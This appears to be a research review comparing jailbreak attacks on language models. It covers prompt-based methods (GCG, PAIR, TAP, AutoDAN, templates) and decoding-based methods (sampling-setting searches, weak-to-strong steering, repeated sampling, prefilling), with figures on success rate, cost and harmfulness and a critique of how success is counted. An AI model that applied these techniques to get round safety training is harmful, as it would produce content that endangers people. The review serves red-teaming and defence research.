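# Comparing decoding-based and prompt-based jailbreaks on success rate, speed and output quality

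## What are decoding-based and prompt-based jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for a phishing email. Prompt-based jailbreaks change the text the model reads by wrapping the request in a story, rewording it, translating it, or attaching a string of characters that makes a refusal less likely. Decoding-based jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and alter how a program turns the model's probabilities into text. Prompt-based methods are far more common. Sixteen of the 17 jailbreaks collected in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) alter the request. In this report, the target model is the model under attack, and the base request is the original harmful request from a test set, before any attack changes it.

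### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model reads the prompt and everything it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product:

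P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer. Greedy decoding may not find the most probable answer overall. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that a very probable continuation may follow a less probable first word, which greedy decoding never chooses.

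The alternative is to draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Users can adjust the draw with a few settings, the best known of which is temperature. A temperature T raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and only three tokens can come next. The first opens a refusal, the second an evasive answer and the third a compliant answer, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability, which gives 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100. Dividing these by their sum, 1.349, gives the last row of the table.

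| Temperature | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.222 | 0.074 |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the compliant opening about seven times as likely. The ranking of the tokens by probability stays the same, so greedy decoding would choose the refusal in every row. *BEAVER* (2025) notes that a temperature close to zero amounts to greedy decoding, and a very high one makes all tokens almost equally likely.

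Two other settings remove improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 removes the compliant token, and so does top-p with p = 0.95, because the two more probable tokens add up to 0.99. The settings give different results when the probabilities are more even. With 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, top-k still drops the third token, while top-p keeps all three. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point, and a high temperature makes those more probable too. For that reason, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), practitioners almost always combine temperature with top-k or top-p.

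### Why a model that refuses can still comply

Developers teach refusal partly with example answers and partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model from which it started. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the ideal result of this procedure as a tilt of the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward answers. In symbols,

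π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A low reward makes the exponential small, but it never makes it zero, so a harmful answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability afterwards. Real training only approximates this solution. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experimental work on reinforcement learning: safety training suppresses harmful content, and the ability to produce it remains.

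The suppression is also strongest at the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base models on the same harmful answers. The token probabilities differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less after that. Much of the protection lay in these opening tokens. When the researchers forced the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

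Qi and colleagues trace this to the training material. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason, which is that the training signal concentrates on the early tokens. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In models that still have the weakness, a single unlucky draw at the start can bypass most of the safeguards.

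*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely five models were to answer 313 harmful requests harmfully without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and its occasional mistakes accumulate over 10,000 samples, so part of the rise may come from those mistakes.

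Temperature also affects newer models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen and Gemma models from 2026, on prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused in 91.9% of sampled answers on average. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. A non-refusal can be harmless or useless, so these figures are not rates of harmful answers.

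The same leftover probability also matters for prompt-based jailbreaks. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it. An attacker can therefore search for a prompt that makes a harmful answer more likely, or keep the same prompt and change how the model's tokens are sampled.

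### Prompt-based attacks

Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, uses three levels. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the answers. Gray-box access adds limited signals, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the model's parameters, architecture and gradients, which normally means having a copy of the model.

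Fixed templates are the oldest and simplest method. Someone writes a fictional persona, scenario or output format once, and the attacker inserts each base request into it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists templates as black-box attacks.

PAIR and TAP use another language model to write the jailbreak prompt. In PAIR, this attacker model proposes a prompt, a judge model scores the target model's answer, and the attacker model revises the prompt based on the score. TAP explores several revisions at once in a branching tree and discards the unpromising ones. Both methods need only black-box access to the target model.

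*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string to append to the request. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which changes to the string would make a compliant opening more likely. The search needs white-box access, but the finished string may work on models without it. Strings built on small open models succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

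AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts, varies and recombines them, and keeps the best variants for the next round. *One Leak Away* (2025) classifies AutoDAN as white-box because it selects variants using the target model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns the wanted answer a lower probability.

These access labels vary between papers. LAA combines a template with a random search over an appended string. Chu and colleagues classify it as black-box, but *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classifies it as gray-box, meaning that it uses signals such as token probabilities.

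### Decoding-based attacks

Generation Exploitation, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, varies the sampling settings. The attacker submits the unchanged base request under many settings and keeps the most harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiment used 49 settings with eight answers each, or 392 answers to every request. The attack therefore includes a lot of repeated sampling, which means drawing many answers to the same request and keeping any that succeeds. An attacker can also sample repeatedly without changing the settings.

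Chu and colleagues classify Generation Exploitation as a white-box attack, while Hong and colleagues treat attacks of this kind as gray-box. The gray-box label fits better, since users can change the temperature without knowing the model's weights, as long as the interface allows it.

Other decoding-based attacks change the token probabilities themselves as the model writes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, use two small models, one with safeguards and one without, and apply the difference between their predictions to a much larger target model. The adjustment is largest at the start and shrinks as the answer grows, because the two small models' predictions converge once a harmful answer is under way. The attacker needs the target model's token probabilities at every step, and the team ran its experiments on models with open weights.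 Wang and colleagues describe similar methods for making a model's text less toxic.

Best-of-N falls between the two families. It makes many copies of the base request, each with small random alterations, draws an answer to each copy, and succeeds if any answer is harmful. It needs only black-box access. Like a prompt-based jailbreak, it changes the text, but no alteration builds on an earlier one, and success comes from the number of draws. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes every attack by how many times it revises the prompt and how many answers it draws after each revision. GCG revises the prompt for hundreds of steps and draws one answer at the end, and drawing that answer takes less than 0.01% of the attack's computation. Best-of-N draws one answer for every altered prompt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats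 the number of altered prompts and the number of answers per prompt as independent quantities, and models how temperature affects both.

### Test sets and the attack success rate

Four test sets supply the base requests for most of the comparisons discussed below.

- AdvBench, from the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues, contains 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions.
- MaliciousInstruct contains 100 harmful requests and appeared together with Generation Exploitation.
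- HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced, contains 510 behaviours, of which 400 are purely textual and 110 involve an image.
- JailbreakBench, the work of Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, pairs 100 kinds of misuse with 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which show whether a model refuses too much.

The sets overlap, so similar results on them are not fully independent evidence. JailbreakBench, for example, took 18% of its misuse behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. The sets also vary in quality. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench and assembled 160 questions to cover a wider range. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that a model could answer many of those 160 without breaking any provider's rules. Of the ten questions on political activities,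 they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Including questions that models are allowed to answer raises the measured success rate of every attack, as well as the rate with no attack. Llama 2 answered 31% of the 160 questions without a jailbreak.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of base requests for which an attack succeeds. For n base requests,

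ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if a judge (a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model) decides that the attack on request i succeeded, and 0 if not. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name misleads, because the rate counts goals and not attempts. If one answer out of 392 is harmful, the request can count as a full success. Whether it does depends on the counting rule: one-shot ASR allows a single answer per request, and best-of-K ASR accepts a success in any of K answers.

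Standard benchmarks treat the two families differently. HarmBench computes attack success rate (ASR) with greedy decoding in the target model, following a convention from earlier work to save effort. This suits prompt-based jailbreaks, but it fixes the decoding method, which decoding-based jailbreaks need to change.

### Who needs the comparison

Developers want to find and fix weaknesses before they release a model, and even rare failures matter. Angell and colleagues calculate that if a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give about one such answer daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures from much smaller tests. Safety testers use ASRs to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a new safeguard has helped. People who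 design defences need to know which attacks those defences cover. A filter that rejects prompts made of improbable text may stop a GCG string, but an unaltered base request would pass because it is ordinary prose.

Researchers compare the two families on success rate, speed and output quality. Success rate is the ASR under a stated counting rule and judge. Speed covers how long an attack takes, as well as how many answers it needs from the target model or how much computation it uses. Output quality is how accurate, coherent and useful the elicited answer would be to someone who wanted to use it for harm.

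## What did direct comparisons of the two families report?

Zhao and colleagues compared the two families in the paper that introduced their weak-to-strong attack, first posted in January 2024 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Its main targets were Llama 2 models, so its percentages are now dated. The experiment is still useful because the team measured both how often each attack succeeded and how harmful the answers were. On the larger model, GCG and the searches over sampling settings ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

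### The 2024 experiment

The main targets were the chat versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The base requests came from MaliciousInstruct and a version of AdvBench with 520 requests.

The team ran four prompt-based jailbreaks for comparison. Prefix Injection puts the opening of a harmful answer into the prompt, SelfCipher encodes the conversation, and DeepInception places the request inside nested fictional scenes. The fourth, GCG, ran in a weakened form: the team built a single string on two Vicuna models and then used it on Llama 2, although GCG can also search on the target model itself. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured an ASR of 56% for GCG when the search ran on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 33% when the strings came from Vicuna, barely more than with no attack.

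Zhao and colleagues repeated three decoding-based searches from Generation Exploitation. One tried 20 temperatures, another nine values of top-k, and the third 20 values of top-p. For each request, a scoring function picked the most harmful answer from the search. Each search therefore had nine or 20 attempts per request, and extra attempts alone raise the ASR. For the other attacks, the team used a default temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and leaves little chance of getting a harmful answer through random sampling.

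The team's own attack, weak-to-strong jailbreaking, uses small models to steer the token probabilities of a larger target model. The team ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results.

There were four measures:

- The ASR counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases.
- The harm score came from a reward model trained on human preferences between answers. The team reversed its sign, so that a higher score means a more harmful answer.
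- The GPT-4 score was a rating from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal and 5 is full compliance. GPT-4 rated a random 30% of the data.
- Human raters scored harmfulness from 0 to 5, but only for answers that weak-to-strong jailbreaking produced.

### Success and harm on Llama 2

These are the main AdvBench results. The two weak-to-strong rows differ in the small model used for steering. One uses a model that the team fine-tuned (trained further) to remove its safeguards, and the other uses a base model that never had safety training.

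| Attack | 13B: ASR | 13B: harm score | 70B: ASR | 70B: harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25.4% | 2.45 | 56.2% | 3.06 |
| DeepInception | 32.4% | 2.44 | 2.1% | 0.72 |
| Best temperature | 94.0% | 2.54 | 80.3% | 1.84 |
| Best top-k | 95.9% | 2.60 | 61.9% | 1.16 |
| Best top-p | 94.8% | 2.64 | 61.3% | 1.19 |
| Weak-to-strong, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 3.85 | 99.2% | 3.90 |
| Weak-to-strong, base | 39.8% | 3.07 | 35.7% | 3.11 |

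On the 13B model, the temperature search succeeded almost four times as often as GCG, and the harm scores were nearly equal. On the 70B model, it again had the higher ASR (80.3% against 56.2%) but a much lower harm score (1.84 against 3.06). The 70B results on MaliciousInstruct followed the same pattern, with an ASR of 99.0% and a harm score of 2.56 for the temperature search, against 79.0% and 3.39 for GCG.

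The likely reason is that the word list passes any answer that avoids the listed phrases, even if it is vague or irrelevant. The temperature search's average GPT-4 score on the 70B model was 1.75, and a score of 2 means the answer does not directly address the request and offers a warning or general information. Many of the 80.3% were probably answers of that kind.

The averages themselves have a problem. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they include refusals, and the published numbers point both ways. With the base model as its helper, weak-to-strong jailbreaking succeeded on 35% of MaliciousInstruct requests to the 70B model and had an average GPT-4 score of 3.64. If the other 65% were refusals with a score of 1, the average could not be higher than

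0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.40

so this average seems to leave refusals out. The same model under no attack had no successes on MaliciousInstruct and an average of 1.00, which must come from refusals. Prefix Injection, SelfCipher and DeepInception have GPT-4 averages between 0.31 and 0.51 on the 70B model, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

On the 70B model, GCG's successful answers were more harmful than the temperature search's under either reading of the AdvBench averages. If the averages cover every answer and refusals score 1, the successful answers average about 1.9 for the temperature search and 4.8 for GCG. If the averages cover only successful answers, they are 1.75 and 3.15. On the 13B model, the temperature search got many more successes than GCG, and their quality was roughly the same, with GPT-4 scores of 2.43 for the search and 2.59 for GCG.

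These results don't establish which family is better overall. The success rates of three of the four prompt-based attacks fell from 25–32% on the 13B model to 1–4% on the 70B model, while GCG's more than doubled. GCG's result came from a single transferred string, so its success on the larger model may be partly due to luck.

Running the main experiments without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message, also helped the sampling searches. According to Zhao and colleagues, the original Generation Exploitation experiments had no success when the system prompt was present. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking still succeeded on at least 96.5% of requests with a system prompt.

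### How much the winning attack adds

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking with the fine-tuned helper leads on both measures. But the fine-tuned 7B helper alone answered 96.5% of the AdvBench requests, with a GPT-4 score of 3.47. Steering the 70B target model raised these figures to 99.2% and 4.07, so the larger model mainly improved the content of the answers.

With the base model as helper, the ASR dropped to 39.8% on the 13B model and 35.7% on the 70B model, far below the rates for the sampling searches, though the harm scores stayed above 3. The near-perfect ASR depends on a helper whose safeguards have already been removed.

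Zhao and colleagues also report an ASR above 99% on three models from other developers, but these models had little resistance to begin with. With no attack, the word list already counted 85.0% of Vicuna-13B's answers on AdvBench as successes, 92.1% of InternLM-20B's and 67.7% of Baichuan2-13B's. The effect is clearer in the harm scores, which rose from 2.81 to 4.31 for Vicuna and from 2.47 to 4.82 for Baichuan2. In a later test on Llama 3 70B, the attack had an ASR above 95% and a harm score of 3.74 on MaliciousInstruct, but the team gave no results for rival attacks on that model.

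The human ratings are a limited check on the automatic measures. Two workers rated each of 100 answers that the 13B model gave to MaliciousInstruct requests under the attack, and the team kept the higher rating. The raters agreed with the word list on every success. But the word list had already marked 99% of these answers as successes, so the comparison could show little about how often it counts a useless answer as a success. Nobody rated the answers from GCG or the sampling searches, where the word list and the harm scores disagree most. The human ratings correlated with the reward model's scores at 0.43 and with GPT-4's at 0.47. These correlations leave a lot of disagreement about individual answers, though Zhao and colleagues call them strong.

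### Comparison with fine-tuning the target

An attacker who has a model's weights can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. This method belongs to neither family because it changes the model, but Zhao and colleagues included it as a strong alternative.

| Target model | Fine-tuning: ASR | Fine-tuning: harm score | Weak-to-strong: ASR | Weak-to-strong: harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
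| Llama 2 13B | 93.7% | 3.73 | 99.4% | 3.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 97.5% | 4.38 | 100.0% | 4.31 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 97.9% | 4.39 | 99.2% | 4.82 |

On AdvBench, weak-to-strong jailbreaking and fine-tuning had similar ASRs, and fine-tuning had a slightly higher harm score on Vicuna. On MaliciousInstruct, weak-to-strong jailbreaking had the higher harm score on all three models, with the largest gap on Baichuan2 (5.01 against 4.05). The team guesses that its attack amplifies the difference between the safe and unsafe helpers, and so pushes the target model further than ordinary fine-tuning would. The comparison only covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. The main practical reason to use the attack is that much larger models are expensive to fine-tune, but the team had no fine-tuned versions of those models to compare it with.

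### What "one forward pass" counts

Zhao and colleagues present their attack as efficient, with "just one forward pass per example". A forward pass runs the input through the network once, and a backward pass computes gradients, which training and GCG both need. They estimate the minimum number of passes for a successful jailbreak as follows.

| Approach | What the attacker changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
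|---|---|---|---|
| Another model writes the prompt | Prompt | About 10 | 0 |
| Prompt optimization | Prompt | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Fine-tuning the target model | Weights | 1 | About 100 |
| Search over sampling settings | System prompt and settings | About 10 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong | Nothing listed | 1 | 0 |

One forward pass normally gives the probabilities for one next token, so a model needs about 200 passes to write a 200-token answer. The "1" in the table makes sense only as one complete answer, or one target call. On that reading, the figure is a fair measure of an advantage over the sampling searches, which needed nine to 20 answers per request in this experiment.

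It leaves out the two helper models, which also run at every token. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two 7B helpers add about 20% to the computation of a 70B target model, and they call the extra computation negligible when the target is much larger than the helpers. By the same calculation, two 7B helpers more than double the computation for the 13B target model, because together they have 14 billion parameters. The team also tried helpers with 1.3 billion parameters, which reduced the extra computation on the 70B model to 3.7% and gave an ASR of 74.0% on AdvBench.

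The count of zero backward passes excludes fine-tuning the unsafe helper. The same table lists about 100 backward passes for fine-tuning a target model. An attacker has to fine-tune the small helper only once and can reuse it for any number of requests, so the added computation may be minor in practice. But no version in the main experiment reached 99% success without this preparation. The base-model version, which needs none, had an ASR below 40%.

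The counts for the other approaches are also inconsistent. Every backward pass in training follows a forward pass, so fine-tuning cannot involve 100 of one and only one of the other. The table also has no row for fixed templates such as DeepInception, which can work with one answer and no helper models. It lists nothing that the weak-to-strong attacker changes, although the attack alters the token probabilities at every step. The appendix describes the threat model as white-box, with the target model running on the attacker's own computer. A fuller comparison of computation would need FLOPs or running times for every model involved.

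### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few later papers appear to test both families in one experiment, and some deliberately leave one out. *JailMeter* (2026), an evaluation framework, builds its test set from 60 malicious questions and 11 attacks. It excludes Generation Exploitation as unsuitable for such a data set. The exclusion is understandable, since that attack leaves the prompt unchanged and so produces no attack prompt to include, but it means the scores cover only prompt-based attacks.

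*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) compares its attack with a variant of GCG, but both attacks are decoding-based. The researchers replaced standard GCG, which is prompt-based, with a variant that works during decoding so that both attacks would share a threat model. Their own attack had an ASR of 85.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, against 53.0% for the variant, and 48.5% against 21.5% on Qwen2.5 14B.

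Prefilling is a borderline case because it adds text but leaves the sampling rule unchanged. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) compared prefilling with GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, using a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model. GCG did hardly better than no attack on the Llama and Gemma models, even with a separate search for every request. All three prefilling variants beat GCG on every model, and one reached a 98% success rate on the Qwen model. These results show how much the opening words matter, but they do not settle which family is stronger, since prefilling does not fit clearly into either.

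The broadest direct comparison is *JailbreakRadar*, in which Chu and colleagues extended their earlier assessment to nine target models. Its only decoding-based attack is Generation Exploitation, which they could run only on the five models they hosted. The table gives the ASR on those five models for a selection of attacks, along with the average time for all 160 questions. All averages cover the same five models.

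| Attack | Vicuna | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 100% | 93% | 88% | 88% | 55% | 85% | 686 |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 90% | 58% | 52% | 50% | 70% | 699 |
| Generation Exploitation | 95% | 80% | 72% | 50% | 44% | 68% | 341 |
| GCG | 87% | 44% | 56% | 51% | 48% | 57% | 2,162 |
| TAP | 74% | 76% | 44% | 47% | 43% | 57% | 850 |
| PAIR | 76% | 54% | 48% | 46% | 41% | 53% | 784 |
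| No attack | 52% | 38% | 31% | 39% | 39% | 40% | – |

Generation Exploitation ranks third on success rate and takes about half as long as the two attacks ahead of it. Chu and colleagues recommend treating the times only as a rough guide, because many of the prompt-based attacks call outside services whose speed varies. They also set the time for fixed templates to zero, so the fastest attacks in the study are prompt-based.

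Chu and colleagues counted success differently for the two families. Generation Exploitation drew 50 answers to each question, each under a different setting, and succeeded if any one of them did. The other attacks got one answer to each prompt they tried. Attacks that use a helper model could revise the prompt up to 50 times, while those that use a fixed template got one attempt. Chu and colleagues also did not draw 50 answers at the default setting, so the rise from 40% with no attack to 68% with Generation Exploitation mixes the effect of changing the settings with the effect of making more attempts.

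The gain is small on the newer models. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the questions with no attack and 44% under Generation Exploitation. The attack succeeded on 87% of the questions about impersonation and 83% of those about political activities, but the model had answered 90% of the questions in each category without it. It never succeeded on questions about terrorism or disinformation, and its ASR was 7% on those about malicious software and illegal activities.

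In some categories, the ASR was lower with the attack than without it. For adult content, it was 100% with no attack and 67% with 50 sampled answers. Sampling more answers to the same question should seldom lower the ASR, so the settings or the judging probably differed between the two runs.

Qi and colleagues also tested both families, and their rules for counting successes differ in another way. For GCG they averaged the three most successful of ten runs, because the search sometimes fails. For the sampling search they drew one answer under each of 49 settings. They aimed to measure a worst case for both attacks, but allowed each to retry in a different way.

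The most recent evidence comes from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight prompt-based attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Separately, they sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request from Llama 2 7B, without searching over settings. They used the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Three automated judges gave these results for Llama 2.

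| Judge | Best prompt-based attack | Unchanged request, 100 answers | Unchanged request, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 92% (translation into low-resource languages) | 100% | 0% |
| Trained classifier | 60% (PAIR) | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3 model with scoring rules | 30% (DeepInception) | 50% | 0% |

Repeated sampling beat every prompt-based attack under all three judges, although the best prompt-based attack depended on the judge. However, the number of answers generated per request differed widely between attacks. The prompt-based attacks generated between one and 25, and DeepInception generated only one. When Nguyen and colleagues let DeepInception generate five answers per request on another model, Vicuna-7B, its ASR under the Qwen3 judge rose from 32% to 66%. They did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary between runs.

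## How does the number of attempts change the success rate?

Extra attempts raise an attack's ASR even if each one is no more likely to work, because a request counts as a success if any attempt works. So when two attacks get different numbers of attempts, part of the gap between their ASRs comes from that difference. The size of the effect depends on the number of attempts and on how much the chance of success varies between requests.

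### One-shot and best-of-K ASR

Let pᵢ be the probability that one answer to request i succeeds, for a given attack, target model and judge. One-shot ASR is the average of these probabilities over all n requests:

one-shot ASR = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Under best-of-K counting, a request is a success if at least one of K answers succeeds. One answer fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others, all K answers fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K, and the ASR is the average of that:

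best-of-K ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

Suppose each answer succeeds with probability p = 0.01. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers per request. The probability that all of them fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the request counts as a success about 98% of the time, compared with 1% for a single answer.

| Chance that one answer succeeds | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
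| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

The formula fits repeated sampling well, because each new answer to the same prompt is drawn independently. If the attacker changes the sampling settings between draws, p differs from one draw to the next, and the chance that every draw fails is the product of their individual failure probabilities. The formula does not fit attacks such as PAIR, in which each new prompt depends on how the last one did. More attempts still help those attacks, but researchers have to measure how much.

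### Why the average is not enough

Two models with the same average one-shot ASR can have very different best-of-K ASRs, as these invented cases show.

| Chance of success on each request | One-shot ASR | Best-of-49 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for a fifth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% |
| 40% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 20% for every request | 20% | 99.998% |

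For a given average chance of success, best-of-K ASR is lowest when each request either always succeeds or always fails, because another attempt never changes the outcome. It is highest when all requests have the same chance of success, because almost every request then succeeds eventually.

With greedy decoding, repeated attempts at the same request usually all succeed or all fail, although small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran greedy decoding five times on each of 876 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text all five times for 73.4% of them, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Most of the differences did not affect whether the model refused, so a benchmark that uses greedy decoding provides little information about how successful repeated sampling could be.

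### A comparison of 392 answers with one

The best-known example of unequal counting is Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their own method, Generation Exploitation, was more effective.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the 89% for Generation Exploitation is close to a best-of-392 ASR, because a scoring model picked the most harmful of the 392 answers and a separate judge then decided whether that answer was a success. The 31% for GCG is a one-shot ASR, because the model gave one answer to the final prompt of a 500-step search. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one.

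GCG also produces many prompts before its final one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 prompts from the search and count a success if any of them worked. GCG's ASR would probably rise under that rule, but the published figures aren't enough to determine by how much, or which attack is stronger.

### Do the sampling settings matter?

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and the same 100 requests from MaliciousInstruct. For each request, they drew 49 answers under each of the original 49 settings, or about 240,000 answers per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original experiment stopped at 1.0.

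On the 13B model, one-shot ASR stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. Best-of-49 ASR rose as the temperature, top-k or top-p increased. The 13B results partly contradict the original paper's claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable, if that means a single answer is more likely to be harmful. On the 7B model, however, one-shot ASR rose more clearly with temperature.

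The results for individual requests explain the difference on the 13B model. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose from almost zero to a small value for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average but had a large effect on best-of-49 ASR, because 49 attempts can turn a small chance into a likely success.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that decoding settings do not raise the ASR by themselves, but that combining more random settings with many attempts does. The settings still matter to an attacker who samples repeatedly, because 49 answers drawn at a very low temperature are mostly the same refusal.

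Larsen found a similar pattern in newer models. The experiment used unmodified requests from AdvBench and HarmBench on two Qwen models, a Llama and a Gemma, with four temperatures and five random seeds for each. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels in different runs. The average share of requests whose labels differed between seeds at the same temperature rose from 7.8% under greedy decoding to 19.4% at a temperature of 1. But full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, possibly because the answers were less coherent. Some of the differences came from the judge, which occasionally labelled identical answers differently.

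Raising the sampling temperature helps the attacker only up to a point. Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each unmodified request at a range of temperatures. The ASR peaked at a temperature of about 1 and dropped sharply above that, as the answers became incoherent. Their judge scores how specific and convincing an answer is, so incoherent text rarely passes. With a more lenient judge, the ASR could peak at a higher temperature.

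### Unmodified requests as a baseline

If repeated sampling works without any jailbreak, an attack that makes many attempts has to succeed more often than repeated sampling alone. Most papers report a weaker baseline, the share of requests that the model answers when asked once. Comparing that baseline with a best-of-K attack success rate (ASR) attributes the effect of the extra attempts to the attack.

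Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of the number of attempts with the 160 questions that Chu and colleagues used to compare 17 jailbreaks. They drew 50 answers to each unmodified question from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. The best-of-50 ASR was 83%, compared with 31% from asking each question once. LAA, the best of the 17 jailbreaks on this model, reached 88%.

The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers but did not test this. The temperature was also well above the point at which Llama 3.1's answers became incoherent in the experiment by Beyer and colleagues, so some of the 83% may be text that the judge wrongly accepted. Some of it also comes from questions that models are allowed to answer.

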